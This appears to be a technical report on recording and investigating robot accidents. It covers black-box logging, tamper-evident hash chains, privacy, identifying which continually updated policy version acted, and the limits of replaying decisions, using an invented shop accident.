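### Recording continuously or after a trigger

Continuous recording, as Winfield and Jirotka proposed, captures events that nobody thought to look for. It fails when the disk fills up or the recording program stalls, but if the program numbers its records, missing numbers reveal the failure. A triggered recorder needs much less space because it saves data only around an event such as a collision, but it misses any event that does not trigger it. Robot 7's arm might brush a plastic bottle too lightly for any collision sensor to detect, and the shop would then have no file for 14:32, just as if there had been no accident.

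A rolling buffer combines the two approaches. The robot records continuously over its oldest data, and after a collision, a safety stop or a button press by staff, it copies the last few minutes to storage that won't be overwritten. The main risk is that nobody presses the button in time. At the training log's rate, a 1 TB drive would hold about 42 hours of data, or five shop days, so the recording would be gone if the customer complained a week later. If the robot kept only the images behind each decision, the same drive would hold about 77 shop days. Under the draft standard, the box stores the time of its oldest record, so investigators could see that the recording had been overwritten.

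### Sampling rates and missing messages

A high sampling rate can make a log look more detailed than it is. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) examines 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. In 90.3% of the rows, all 73 sensor channels repeated the row before. New readings arrived about 50 times a second, but only nine times a second in one recording, and two recordings contained stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. Robot 7 would make 49 decisions during the longer stall. The file would still look complete, and someone would find the fault only by comparing neighbouring rows. The original format had no packet counter, so the researchers could not tell whether the network had lost data or a computer had stalled. The current logger records the counter in every row.

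A recorder can also miss different messages from the ones the policy missed. Many robots use ROS 2, a software framework in which programs send each other messages, and its usual recorder is rosbag2. *ros2probe* (2026) dropped about 10% of the messages on a network and compared what rosbag2 recorded with what the receiving program got. The overall loss rates were similar, at 11.1% for rosbag2 and 9.2% for the program, but rosbag2 missed only 9% of the messages that the program missed. An investigator could therefore find an image of the customer in the log and wrongly conclude that the policy had received it, and the overall loss rates would not reveal the mistake. The paper's own tool avoids this problem by reading the same network traffic that reaches the receiving program. Recording at the policy's input, with an identifier for each image, would also avoid it.

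### Storage on the robot or in the cloud

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes an early black box for hospital robots that move beds and trolleys. The box is a small onboard computer with a memory card, designed to have its own power supply. It copies its data to a central server when the robot returns to charge. Local storage works without a network, but evidence can be lost if the box is damaged or stolen, or if the card fills up. The design also lets filters ignore insignificant changes in a signal, so a gap in the log could mean either a steady reading or a dead sensor. To distinguish the two, the box would also need to log a regular sign that each sensor is working.

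A recording can be lost even if the disk is undamaged. In ground tests for *Learning in Orbit* (2026), an experiment with machine learning on a spacecraft, compressing a 5 GB ROS 2 recording delayed its completion by about ten minutes. The researchers warn that data can be difficult to recover if the recorder has not finished writing them to its database. They switched to compressing the files after recording. If someone cut the power to robot 7 right after the accident, an unfinished file would indicate this problem. The box's own power supply would help prevent it.

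Storing the evidence in the cloud protects it from whatever happens to the robot, but the connection must be fast enough to upload it. Sending the training log continuously would take about 53 megabits a second per robot, or 840 for all sixteen. Collective Experience Learning used a dedicated link of 30 gigabits a second, which few shops have. Sending the images each decision was based on would take only about 58 megabits a second for all sixteen robots.

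Wireless connections also drop out. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (2025) explains that the robot's software does not detect the break and keeps adding messages to a buffer. After a ten-second break in the paper's test, the system released up to 400 stored messages at once, which caused collisions and further retransmissions. A log with only arrival times would show a ten-second gap and then a rush of events, so each message also needs a timestamp from when its data was captured. A smaller buffer prevents the rush but may lose some of the data recorded during the break.

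Robot 7 would do best to save everything locally first, send the small fields and hashes to the cloud immediately, and upload the images while it charges. If the robot were destroyed before charging, the cloud copy would still identify the policy and its commands, but nobody could rerun the decision without the images.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

After an accident, the shop and the robot's maker may both want the log to favour them. The draft standard gives each record a checksum that can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A hash chain makes editing harder by linking each record to the one before. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence about AI agents, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

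*Traceable World State* (2026) applies a hash chain to a log of a robot's surroundings. It calculates the hash of record i as:

h_i = SHA256(C(v_i, i, h_{i−1}, u_i))

Here u_i is the new data, i is the record's number, v_i is the version of the record format, and h_{i−1} is the hash of the previous record. C writes these items in one fixed form, because even a change in spacing would change the hash. SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

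To add a record, the software checks the existing chain and the new data, uses the last hash to calculate the new one, and makes the operating system write the record to disk. To verify the log, it repeats the calculations from the start, stops at the first error, and reports the line number and cause. Checking the whole chain before every addition would become slow for robot 7, which makes 28,800 decisions in eight hours. The software could start a new file for each episode, beginning with the last hash of the old file.

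Suppose someone edits decision 196 so that the arm seems to have stopped after target 10 instead of target 22. The record no longer matches its hash. If the editor calculates a new hash, decision 197 still contains the old one, so the editor must also update every later record and recalculate its hash. A computer can do that quickly, without a secret key. The editor could also delete everything after 14:31 and leave a shorter but valid chain.

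Both tricks fail if someone outside the dispute already holds a later hash. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes a trusted log notary that stores such information for many devices, using about 8 KB per device per hour, or about 1 MB a day for the sixteen robots. The notary must be independent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that a cloud operator can't be trusted to protect the log when it is a party to the dispute. If the maker of robot 7 runs the server, the maker's copy of the hashes would prove little to the customer.

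A secret key can also protect the log. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes SealFS, which uses one to authenticate each addition to a log. Investigators can then check the log using a safe copy of the key and detect removed records or shortened files. The key protects only data written before an attacker gained control of the machine.

A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true when the robot wrote it. A camera may have frozen, the clock may have been wrong, or the maker may have programmed the robot not to log safety stops. Investigators can check some entries against other evidence, such as footage from a shop security camera or the server's list of issued versions.

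### Privacy in shops and homes

The cameras that might help an injured customer also film everyone else who passes the shelf. Most of these people will never have an accident with a robot, and they may not know it is recording. Staff may reasonably worry that their employer will use the recordings to measure how fast they work. In a home, the images may show children, medicines or visitors, and residents cannot avoid the robot by going elsewhere. An accident recorder therefore needs a stronger justification than the possibility that its data might be useful one day.

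The simplest remedy is to keep less data. A one-hour buffer would hold little about any passer-by, but if a bruise appeared the morning after an accident, the recording would already be gone. A shop could also leave out sound, since the draft standard allows sound recording but does not require it. An investigator would then miss a shouted warning or an instruction that the robot misheard.

Blurring faces and bodies protects people who appear in the images, but rerunning the policy on a blurred image might produce a different movement. The blur might also hide whether the customer had reached for the bottle. Storing only the small images that entered the network keeps the policy's input unchanged. These images reveal less than the original pictures, though someone who knew the customer might still recognise her. An investigator would lose fine detail, such as whether the label was wet.

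Encryption keeps all the evidence while restricting who can see it. An outside body could hold the key and release it only after an incident. This slows the investigation and delays the shop's decision on whether to stop the other robots, and a lost key would make the log useless. Encryption also does not resolve the objections of people who don't want to be filmed at all.

People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can change. *NovaFabric* describes a way to remove data while leaving a verifiable record that it was removed. A simpler method is to store images outside the hash chain and put only their hashes in it. The shop can then delete an image without breaking the chain, but an investigator will know only that the image once existed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing withheld evidence from evidence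 that was never captured, so the log should also record who deleted the image and under which rule.

Keeping some fields longer than others would reduce the conflict. A decision record without images takes up only a few kilobytes, so robot 7 could keep a year of them on an ordinary memory card. The shop might delete images after a week unless someone reported an incident, and keep the other fields for a year. An investigator who arrived in the second month could still find out which version moved the arm and when the safety program stopped it, but could not rerun the decision without the images.

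## Establishing which model version acted

The version number in robot 7's decision record identifies the policy only if the robot recorded it correctly, and an engineer can test that policy only if someone kept a copy. Neither is certain in a fleet that replaces its policy dozens of times a day. How hard it is to meet these conditions depends partly on how the server sends new versions to the robots.

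### How new versions reach the robots

Wang and colleagues' system, Learning While Deploying, trains its policy in two stages. Before the robots start work, the policy learns from 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, including human demonstrations, attempts by older policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored how the tasks go wrong. About a third of the hours show failures. Then the 16 robots begin work, four on grocery restocking and three on each of the four longer tasks, while a central server continues training the policy. A four-hour run produces about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

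Each robot uploads every episode as soon as the episode ends. The server fills about half of every training batch with new experience and half with the earlier recordings. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward an action chunk will lead to, and training adjusts the policy towards chunks with higher estimated reward. Every 50 training steps, the server sends the updated policy to all the robots, which load it only between episodes.

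In an eight-hour test with 1,604 episodes, robots received a new policy a median of 38 seconds after the server published it, and the 99th percentile was 55 seconds. An episode typically became available for training 41 seconds after the robot produced it. The paper describes the 38-second delay as lasting until the robot has loaded the policy for its next attempt. But the figure probably leaves out the wait for the current attempt to finish, because each of the 16 robots completed about one episode every five minutes, so that wait alone would often exceed 55 seconds.

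The policy scored 0.95 on average with online updates and 0.88 with the first stage alone. Grocery restocking had little room to improve, but the average on the longer tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.91, and tea brewing rose from 0.72 to 0.89. Human evaluators gave partial credit for each step of the longer tasks, so those scores are not rates of complete success. An investigator who used the morning's policy to explain an afternoon accident could therefore be testing one that performs noticeably differently from the one that acted.

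Learning While Deploying builds on *SOP*, an earlier system in which ten robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes. SOP's server publishes a policy every 25 training steps, twice as often as the server in Learning While Deploying, and the robots receive it within seconds or tens of seconds. The language model inside SOP's policy stays frozen, so the server sends only the changed parts, a file of about 780 MB. Learning While Deploying also freezes the image encoder and updates only the action expert, which has about 300 million parameters.

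A company that adds robots to its fleet should also expect the policy to change more each hour. In a restocking experiment with *SOP*, one robot needed 174 minutes to bring the policy to an 80% success rate, while four robots needed 72 minutes.

*SOP* changes a robot's policy only between episodes because a mid-episode change would corrupt the recording for training. This rule also helps an investigator, since one set of parameters produced every decision the policy made in an episode. Without it, robot 7's policy could have changed between approaching the shelf and swinging its arm.

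### Why the time of the accident is not enough

An investigator of the invented accident could identify the wrong model version from only the time, 14:32:06, and the server's release log. The log lists version 65 at 14:20, version 66 at 14:25 and version 67 at 14:30, so version 67 is the obvious guess, but robot 7's decision record shows that it was using a different version.

The investigator can at least narrow the possibilities. Let t be the time of the accident, L the longest possible episode, p_k the time at which the server published version k, and d the longest delivery delay. Version k could have been acting only if:

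p_k ≤ t and p_{k+1} + d > t − L

The first condition means the server had already published version k. The second means the next version might not have arrived when the episode began, even if the episode was as long as possible. With L at five minutes and d at 55 seconds, versions 66 and 67 both meet these conditions.

During the first 55 seconds after each release, three versions are candidates. If the accident had happened at 14:30:30, the episode could have begun at 14:25:30, before version 66 reached the robot, so version 65 would also be a candidate. An investigator who relies on a customer's memory of "about half past two" must consider all three. A network fault that delayed version 66 by more than about two minutes would also leave three candidates at 14:32. If the server published a version every minute, there would be six or seven.

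If we knew that the episode began at 14:28:51, we could identify the model as version 66, assuming delivery worked normally. But the robot might have restarted and loaded an old copy from its disk, or an engineer might have returned the fleet to an earlier version after a bad update. Real release times are also less regular than in the invented shop, because both research systems count training steps rather than minutes. Tagging every decision with the model version, as the 96-robot system does, makes these inferences unnecessary.

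### A recall defined by software version

Car companies have an easier version of this problem because they release software in discrete steps. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because of how the vehicles behaved around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) defines the recall by software version. The recall covers the release of 20 August 2025 and any later software before the release of 5 November.

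A car with the affected software would slow or stop for a school bus, but the software might then calculate that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. In that case, the car would drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers traced this to a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. Earlier releases also had the features for making way for priority vehicles, but did not produce this behaviour.

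Even with discrete releases, the date of an incident may not be enough to identify the version. The August software reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, during the rollout. Another recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034*, describes a release dated 7 November 2024 that took until 26 December to reach every car.

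Waymo therefore used the software on each vehicle to determine which ones to recall. It did the same for a recall over flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had this information because it owned all the vehicles. A company that sells its robots to shops would need another way to find out which version each machine is running, such as a term in the sales contract.

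The two releases that define the school-bus recall were 77 days apart. Over the same period, the invented shop server would publish 7,392 versions. A recall notice could still give a range, such as versions 61 to 74 from a particular day, but someone would first have to test saved copies to find where the fault began and ended. If the fault grew slightly with each of a hundred updates, choosing a first faulty version would be partly arbitrary.

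### What identifies the system that acted

A model version is one exact set of parameters, and its hash can distinguish it from other versions with the same number. If the hypothetical server restarts its version numbers at 1 every morning, there is a version 66 every day, but each has a different hash.

When a server sends only the parts of a model that changed, the robot combines this small update with a much larger file that it may have had for months. A hash of the update alone would not reveal that robot 7 had combined it with the wrong large file. The robot should therefore hash each part and then hash the list of results, which gives one value that changes if any part changes. Robots may also convert parameters to a lower precision so that the policy runs faster. Conversion changes the parameters, so the robot should calculate the hash afterward, and the server should keep the same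 converted copy.

**Code and configuration.** The same parameters can produce different movements under different settings. *SOP* provides an example in its use of RECAP, a training method that teaches a policy to distinguish ordinary actions from those that led to better results than expected. The robot then chooses its actions according to:

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × (π_ref(a | I, s) / π_ref(a | s))^β

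Here s is the situation, a is an action, and π_ref is the learned policy. The label I prompts the policy to act as it would when doing better than expected. When β is 1, two terms cancel and the robot follows π_ref(a | I, s). A higher β gives more weight to actions that the label makes more likely. The researchers set β to 1 while the robots collected training data and used values from 1.5 to 2.5 when they evaluated the policy. A parameter hash would not change with β, although the robot's actions could.

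Other settings control how the software crops the camera images, how many steps it takes to turn noise into an action chunk, and how much of the chunk the robot carries out. The robot can identify all of these by hashing its installed software together with its settings file. It should recompute the hash whenever either changes, because an engineer might adjust a setting without installing new software.

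The model version's identity also needs a hash of the memory and other context listed in the decision record, because these can change an action even when the parameters stay the same. If a robot also adjusts its own parameters as it works, it must save the resulting version itself, because the server never receives a copy.

**Hardware and calibration.** The record should include the processor type, since different processors can produce slightly different outputs from the same policy and inputs. It should also identify the arm, gripper and cameras, and their calibration. If a technician replaced robot 7's wrist camera at lunchtime, the same policy would receive slightly different images in the afternoon. An engineer who knew only the model version might blame the latest update for a change in behavior caused by the new camera.

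The hashes show whether two decisions came from the same software and state, but not how much two versions differ. Versions with different hashes may behave identically.

### Who or what was in control

Even the exact version of the policy is misleading if other software caused the arm's movement. Many robots have several layers of software. A planning program might divide "restock the top shelf" into smaller instructions, the policy might turn each instruction into movements, and a safety program might slow or stop the arm. These layers can change at different times, and another company may run the planner. If the planner had told robot 7 to move the bottle to the left, an engineer could test version 66 of the policy for weeks without finding out why the robot moved it. The log therefore needs to include the version and output of every layer that contributed to the movement.

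People can contribute to a robot's action without taking control of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

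No human drove the car during this incident, so a log entry naming the automated system as the controller would be correct, but it would omit the wrong answer given just before the car moved. A robot's log should therefore record control and advice separately, including who gave the advice and the exact question they were answering.

The Austin incident happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road-safety agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after it was installed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If human answers contributed to some of the later incidents, comparing software versions would not fully explain them.

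Robot training systems can make a human's movements hard to separate from the policy's. When an operator takes over in Learning While Deploying, the server stores the operator's movements as ordinary experience. Wang and colleagues describe each stored record as a situation, an action chunk, a reward and the situation that followed. This description includes neither the policy version nor the person or program that chose the action. The server numbers each snapshot of its training data, so an engineer could establish what data were available at a particular training step, but not whose movements they contained.

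Mixing the policy's actions with an operator's may also affect training. Wang and colleagues found that learning from longer stretches of an episode worked less well during deployment, and suggest that such stretches may contain both kinds of action. They use a label that marks human corrections for another training method in the same experiments, so adding such a label is clearly practical.

A single label for each action chunk would be too coarse for an accident log. Suppose an operator took over from robot 7 after 12 of the 30 target positions in a chunk. The operator would have made the remaining movements, and the swing to the left could have happened before or after the takeover. The robot should record who or what was in control for each target position, about 30 times a second, which would add almost nothing to the size of the log.

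### Keeping every version

If a server overwrites a single file called "latest" with each update, an investigator may be able to identify the exact version a robot used but not examine it, because it no longer exists. The server in the invented example should save each version and its hash before sending it to any robot. If it sends a version and crashes before saving it, a robot could act on a policy that nobody can recover.

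The storage needed depends on how much of the policy changes. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical policy's 3 billion parameters take up 6 GB, so 96 versions a day need 576 GB. If only a part with 300 million parameters changes, each new version takes up 0.6 GB, and the server needs about 58 GB for a day's versions, plus space for one copy of the unchanged part.

| What the server keeps | Size of each update | 96 updates a day | One year, open every day |
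|---|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 6 GB | 576 GB | 210 TB |
| Changed parts, at the file size in SOP | 0.78 GB | 75 GB | 27 TB |
| Only a 300-million-parameter part | 0.6 GB | 58 GB | 21 TB |
| A separate 300-million-parameter part for each of 16 robots | 9.6 GB | 922 GB | 336 TB |

A shared policy takes much less storage because one copy serves all sixteen robots, which together make about 4,800 decisions with each version. Saving only the part that changes would take about 0.13 MB per decision, compared with 0.45 MB for the current images behind the same decision. A company that has room for the images therefore has room for the versions. This advantage would disappear if every robot adapted its own copy, as the last row of the table shows.

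The company could save space by deleting versions that no robot ever used. In the invented shop this would remove very few, because robots finish episodes all the time and some of them load almost every new version. The company could also keep only one version an hour, but then an investigator would have to test version 61 or 73 instead of version 66, and a neighbouring version might not have moved the arm in the same way.

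A better way to save storage is to keep every version for a fixed period and then delete those not involved in an open complaint or investigation. The period should be at least as long as the company keeps the images an engineer would need to rerun a decision. Older versions are still useful for testing how the policy's behaviour changed. Privacy is usually a weaker reason to delete parameters than images, because parameters are not direct recordings of customers, though a model can sometimes retain traces of its training data.

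### Rebuilding a version from its training log

An alternative is to save what went into training and recreate a version when someone needs it. If the server had kept version 61 from 14:00, an engineer could repeat the next five updates to obtain version 66. This may save storage, but the engineer would need everything that affected those updates.

For a system like Learning While Deploying, the engineer would need the starting parameters, every batch of training data in the right order, the random noise in each step, and the training code and settings. The engineer would also need the critic, because its estimates determine how the policy changes, and the running averages that the training software keeps from earlier steps, typically two extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts.

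The training data alone could take up more space than the finished versions. The sixteen invented robots produce about 3 TB of it a day, five times the size of 96 complete copies of the policy. A company that already keeps all its training data for other reasons would need no extra storage. But if it later deleted one customer's images at her request, any update that had used those images could become impossible to repeat, while a saved copy of the policy would still work.

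#### Why the same training gives different parameters

Even with every ingredient, repeating the training may not give exactly the same parameters. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer instead adds 1 to −65,504 first, it cannot represent −65,503 and rounds back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

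Graphics processors add many numbers at once, and different processor models do it in different ways. In another example from Badash and colleagues, multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. Training repeats such operations a huge number of times, and each update starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can accumulate into different parameters and different behaviour.

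Engineers can remove some of this variation by forcing the software to add numbers in a fixed order and by switching off hardware features that vary between runs. Badash and colleagues report that switching off these features often slows the computation significantly. A slower server might miss its five-minute schedule, so a company would have to accept slower learning to be able to rebuild its model versions.

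Another possibility is to round the results of each step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) builds on the fact that differences between processors first appear in the least significant digits, so calculating with extra precision and then rounding removes most of them. The exceptions are results close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The original trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the person repeating the training copies those choices. This keeps the two runs from diverging, but Badash and colleagues note that storing the rounding decisions takes a lot of space.

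The Hawkeye method reproduces the original processor's arithmetic on an ordinary CPU. Its software follows rules worked out from small tests on each type of processor, which showed in what order the processor adds numbers, how much precision it keeps and when it rounds. In tests of large matrix multiplications, Hawkeye matched every result from three generations of NVIDIA processors. The original training needs no changes, but the person repeating it must know which type of processor the trainer used.

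This is the most promising approach for rebuilding a robot's policy, though it does not yet solve the whole problem. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but an exact copy requires every other operation to match too. Learning While Deploying trains on several machines at once, so the order in which they combine their results matters. Repeating a large policy's training on a CPU would also take far longer than the original updates did.

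#### What a proof of learning can establish

Researchers studying how to verify training often accept a close match instead of an exact one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a trainer save intermediate checkpoints and training details so that a verifier could later check that the trainer had done the work. Its original purposes included settling disputes over who owns a model and checking outsourced work. The method requires additional logging but no change to the model or the training algorithm.

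*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a formal definition. The log is a sequence of pairs (θ_i, x̂_i), where θ_i is a saved set of parameters and x̂_i is the data for the next update. The function g is the training rule. A valid log must satisfy this condition at every step:

d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x̂_i)) ≤ ε

The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the update and measures the distance d between the result and the next checkpoint. The distance must not exceed the tolerance ε, which allows for numerical differences between processors. Because the verifier restarts from a saved checkpoint each time, small errors do not build up over the whole training run.

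The tolerance is also this method's weakness in an accident investigation. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many different sets of parameters can lie within the same distance of a checkpoint. A rebuilt version 66 could therefore pass the test without being the version that moved robot 7's arm. The difference would often have no visible effect, but it could matter if the policy was almost evenly balanced between moving left and right.

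A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how someone could replace training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. The altered log would still pass, so passing does not prove that the policy was trained on the listed examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved problems: resisting such attacks and making proofs of learning practical for very large models.

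Later work tries to reduce the storage. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from an epoch, or one pass through the training data, into a single value called a Merkle root and records it in a ledger. It then keeps only the training segments it selects for checking. This works for auditing a scientific experiment, where any sample of the training may reveal a problem. An accident investigator needs one particular version and may not know which until weeks later, when the system has probably deleted it.

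The Merkle root would still be useful in the invented shop if the server also kept the checkpoints. An outside notary could hold the root, a short value covering all 96 versions from a day, and the maker could later prove that its copy of version 66 belonged to that set. A proof of learning could add evidence that version 66 came from version 65 and the logged training data.

If the maker had lost version 66, an engineer could still rebuild it several times on different processors and test each result on the recorded inputs. If every rebuilt policy swung the arm to the left, the missing version probably did too. If only some did, the engineer could not tell which behaviour the policy on robot 7 had.

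## Replaying a decision

Suppose the server kept version 66 of the policy, and an engineer has both that version and robot 7's record of the accident. She can try to rerun the decision. What she learns depends on how much of the event she reruns and how much she only reads from the record.

### Four kinds of replay

The engineer's simplest option is to play back the recorded images, commands and joint positions in order. She can then establish what the robot sensed and did, and whether the safety program stopped the arm before or after the bottle moved, but not what the policy would have done if the bottle had stood elsewhere.

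In an open-loop replay, she feeds the recorded inputs to version 66 again and compares the resulting action chunk with the recorded one. A match is good evidence that this version produced this movement from these inputs. She can also edit an input, for example by moving the bottle in the image, and check whether the chunk changes. But because no arm moves and the next input is again the recorded one, she can't find out whether a different chunk would have spared the customer.

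A closed-loop replay runs the policy in a simulator, a computer model of the shop. The policy's commands move a simulated arm, and the software calculates what the cameras would see next. The result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the bottle, the shelf and the customer.

In a physical re-enactment, a real robot repeats the task with a real bottle and a dummy in the customer's place. The team doesn't have to model friction or light, but it must arrange the scene from an incomplete record. Re-enactment is also slow. If each attempt took five minutes including the reset, a team would manage 96 attempts in an eight-hour day.

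Any rerun can differ from the record even if the engineer makes no mistake. The robot's software, its processor and the simulator can all be nondeterministic, giving different outputs from the same recorded inputs.

### Message timing and order

Some of the variation arises before the policy receives its input. On a robot that uses ROS 2, each program acts on messages as they arrive. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one program finds objects in camera images and a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects. In one run the object finder takes longer, so the planner bases its command at 40 milliseconds on image 2 instead of image 3. If that command causes a fault, a developer who repeats the test with the same images may not see the fault again.

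Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how much message order and timing can vary between runs. They ran a benchmark modelled on self-driving software 20 times, for one minute each. Its planner received messages from six other programs, which form 15 possible pairs of senders. For 12 pairs, how often one sender's message came first varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, and for three pairs the usual order reversed. After start-up, the average delay between a laser scan and the resulting control signal was 2.8 milliseconds in one run and 87.4 milliseconds in another, mainly because two timers had started at different moments.

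A hand moving at one metre per second travels about 8 centimetres in the extra 85 milliseconds. So if the engineer restarts all of robot 7's software and plays the recorded camera messages into it, the policy may receive an image in which the customer's hand is in a different position from the original. She can avoid this by starting from the policy inputs saved in the decision record.

Both groups of researchers remove the variation by fixing in advance when each program reads and writes. When Teper and colleagues did this, the planner processed its messages in the same order in all 20 runs. The average delay in each run rose to about 101 milliseconds, longer than in any run without fixed times. Their method also does not cover systems in which several programs send messages on the same channel.

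A replay on a fixed schedule produces the same behaviour every time, but if robot 7 ran ordinary ROS 2 at 14:32, that may not be what it did in the shop. The schedule helps an investigator only if the robot also used it at work. Otherwise the log must preserve the order in which messages arrived. The tests in *RSLCPP* (2026), a paper on repeatable ROS 2 simulation, suggest a compact way to check that order. Each program in the tests keeps a running value that changes with every message it processes, so a difference in order or timing produces a different final value. Robot 7 could log a similar value calculated from message identifiers, and the engineer could compare it with the value from her replay.

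### Arithmetic on graphics processors

Even with identical inputs, the policy's calculations may vary slightly, because the rounding differences that make training hard to repeat also arise when a finished policy runs. Most research on this concerns language models. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on generating code for graphics processors, distinguishes two causes. Some operations add numbers in whatever order parts of the processor finish, so identical runs can differ, but modern language models seldom use these operations. The more common cause is batching, in which a server handles several requests together and splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch.

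A robot's movement could therefore depend very slightly on how many other robots asked the server for actions at the same moment. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that most of the operations treat every item in a batch alike, so an item's position makes no difference when the batch size is fixed. If that holds for robot policies, the log needs to include the batch size but probably not the images from the other robots in the batch. Robot 7 computes its own actions in a batch of one, so an engineer who ran 600 replays as a single batch to save time would be using different arithmetic from the robot's.

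The number format affects the size of these errors. Large models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. In the usual 32-bit format they are 65,536 times closer together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and finds that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the differences. Using the 32-bit format for robot 7's policy would increase the memory for its parameters from 6 to 12 GB.

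In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab published operations that give the same result at every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these operations make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and their results still differ between types of processor. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, uses only arithmetic that follows a common standard, so that different processors produce identical results. Robot 7 could probably tolerate a 20% slowdown. In its decision record, 190 milliseconds pass between capturing the images and issuing a one-second chunk, so the slowdown would add at most about 40 milliseconds.

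Rounding differences probably affect a robot less than they affect a language model. If a rounding difference changes one word that a language model picks, the rest of the text may change too. A robot policy outputs positions, and a rounding difference normally shifts them too little to notice, unless the policy was almost evenly balanced between two movements. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities a language model assigns to words rather than only the text it writes, which reveals smaller differences. The engineer can similarly compare all 30 target positions in a chunk rather than only checking whether the arm swung left.

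### The random noise behind each movement

The noise from which a VLA generates its actions can cause far larger differences, because the designers meant it to produce variety. If a gripper can go round a bottle on either side, one draw of noise may send it left and another right. The amount of variation depends on the situation, and the engineer can measure it by running the same images through version 66 a thousand times, with fresh noise each time.

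A language model can choose words without randomness by always taking the most probable one. A policy that starts from noise has no obvious default like this. An engineer could start it from zeros every time, but that might produce a movement the robot rarely makes. She could also fix the random seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls random sampling and doesn't affect differences in arithmetic or batching.

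Robot 7's record holds the 480 noise numbers themselves, so the engineer can rerun version 66 with them to check whether it issued the recorded chunk. To estimate how often the policy would swing left in the same situation, the engineer can instead rerun it many times with fresh noise.

### Simulator physics

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) tested CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on video-game software. The researchers set up six scenes in which cars and pedestrians followed scripted paths, and ran each scene 1,000 times. All runs of a scene should have been identical. They recorded all positions every tenth of a second and reported the largest standard deviation in position at any moment.

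With pedestrians alone, the deviation was less than a billionth of a millimetre. In a scene where a car hit a pedestrian, the deviation reached 59 centimetres. It stayed under 1 centimetre in all six scenes when the researchers kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision. They suspect that a busy computer changes the order in which the simulator does its work. In one scene, a car not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later.

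Chance and colleagues advise engineers to end a test at the first collision. That would exclude most of robot 7's work from testing, because its gripper has to touch things. Simulators for robot arms often use other physics software, so the 59-centimetre figure may not apply to them, but an engineer can run the same check by sending identical commands to the simulated arm 1,000 times and measuring how much the bottle's position varies. The acceptable variation depends on the question. Chance and colleagues set their limit at 1 centimetre because, with a tolerance of a metre, they could not tell a collision from a near miss. Robot 7 would need a tighter limit, since a gripper may clear a bottle by only a few millimetres.

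### After the first different action

A closed-loop replay can follow the record only while the policy repeats its recorded actions. Let s_t be the state of the shop at decision t, a_t the robot's action and h_t what the people nearby do. The next state is:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, h_t)

F stands for everything physical, such as friction and gravity. Suppose the simulated arm swings right at decision 196, whereas the real one swung left. The recorded images for decision 197 show an arm on the left and a falling bottle, so they no longer fit the replay, and the simulator has to generate new ones. Any errors in these images can change the next action, which changes the images after that, and the replay may soon look little like what happened in the shop.

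The people are harder to reconstruct than the bottle, because h_t depends on what the robot just did. The log shows how the customer reacted when the arm swung left, but not how she would have reacted if it had swung right, and she may not know either. If the simulated customer follows her recorded path, she may flinch from an arm that is no longer there. If she stands still or follows a model of average human behaviour, the engineer has chosen her reaction. The best the engineer can do is try several plausible reactions and report which of them end in an injury.

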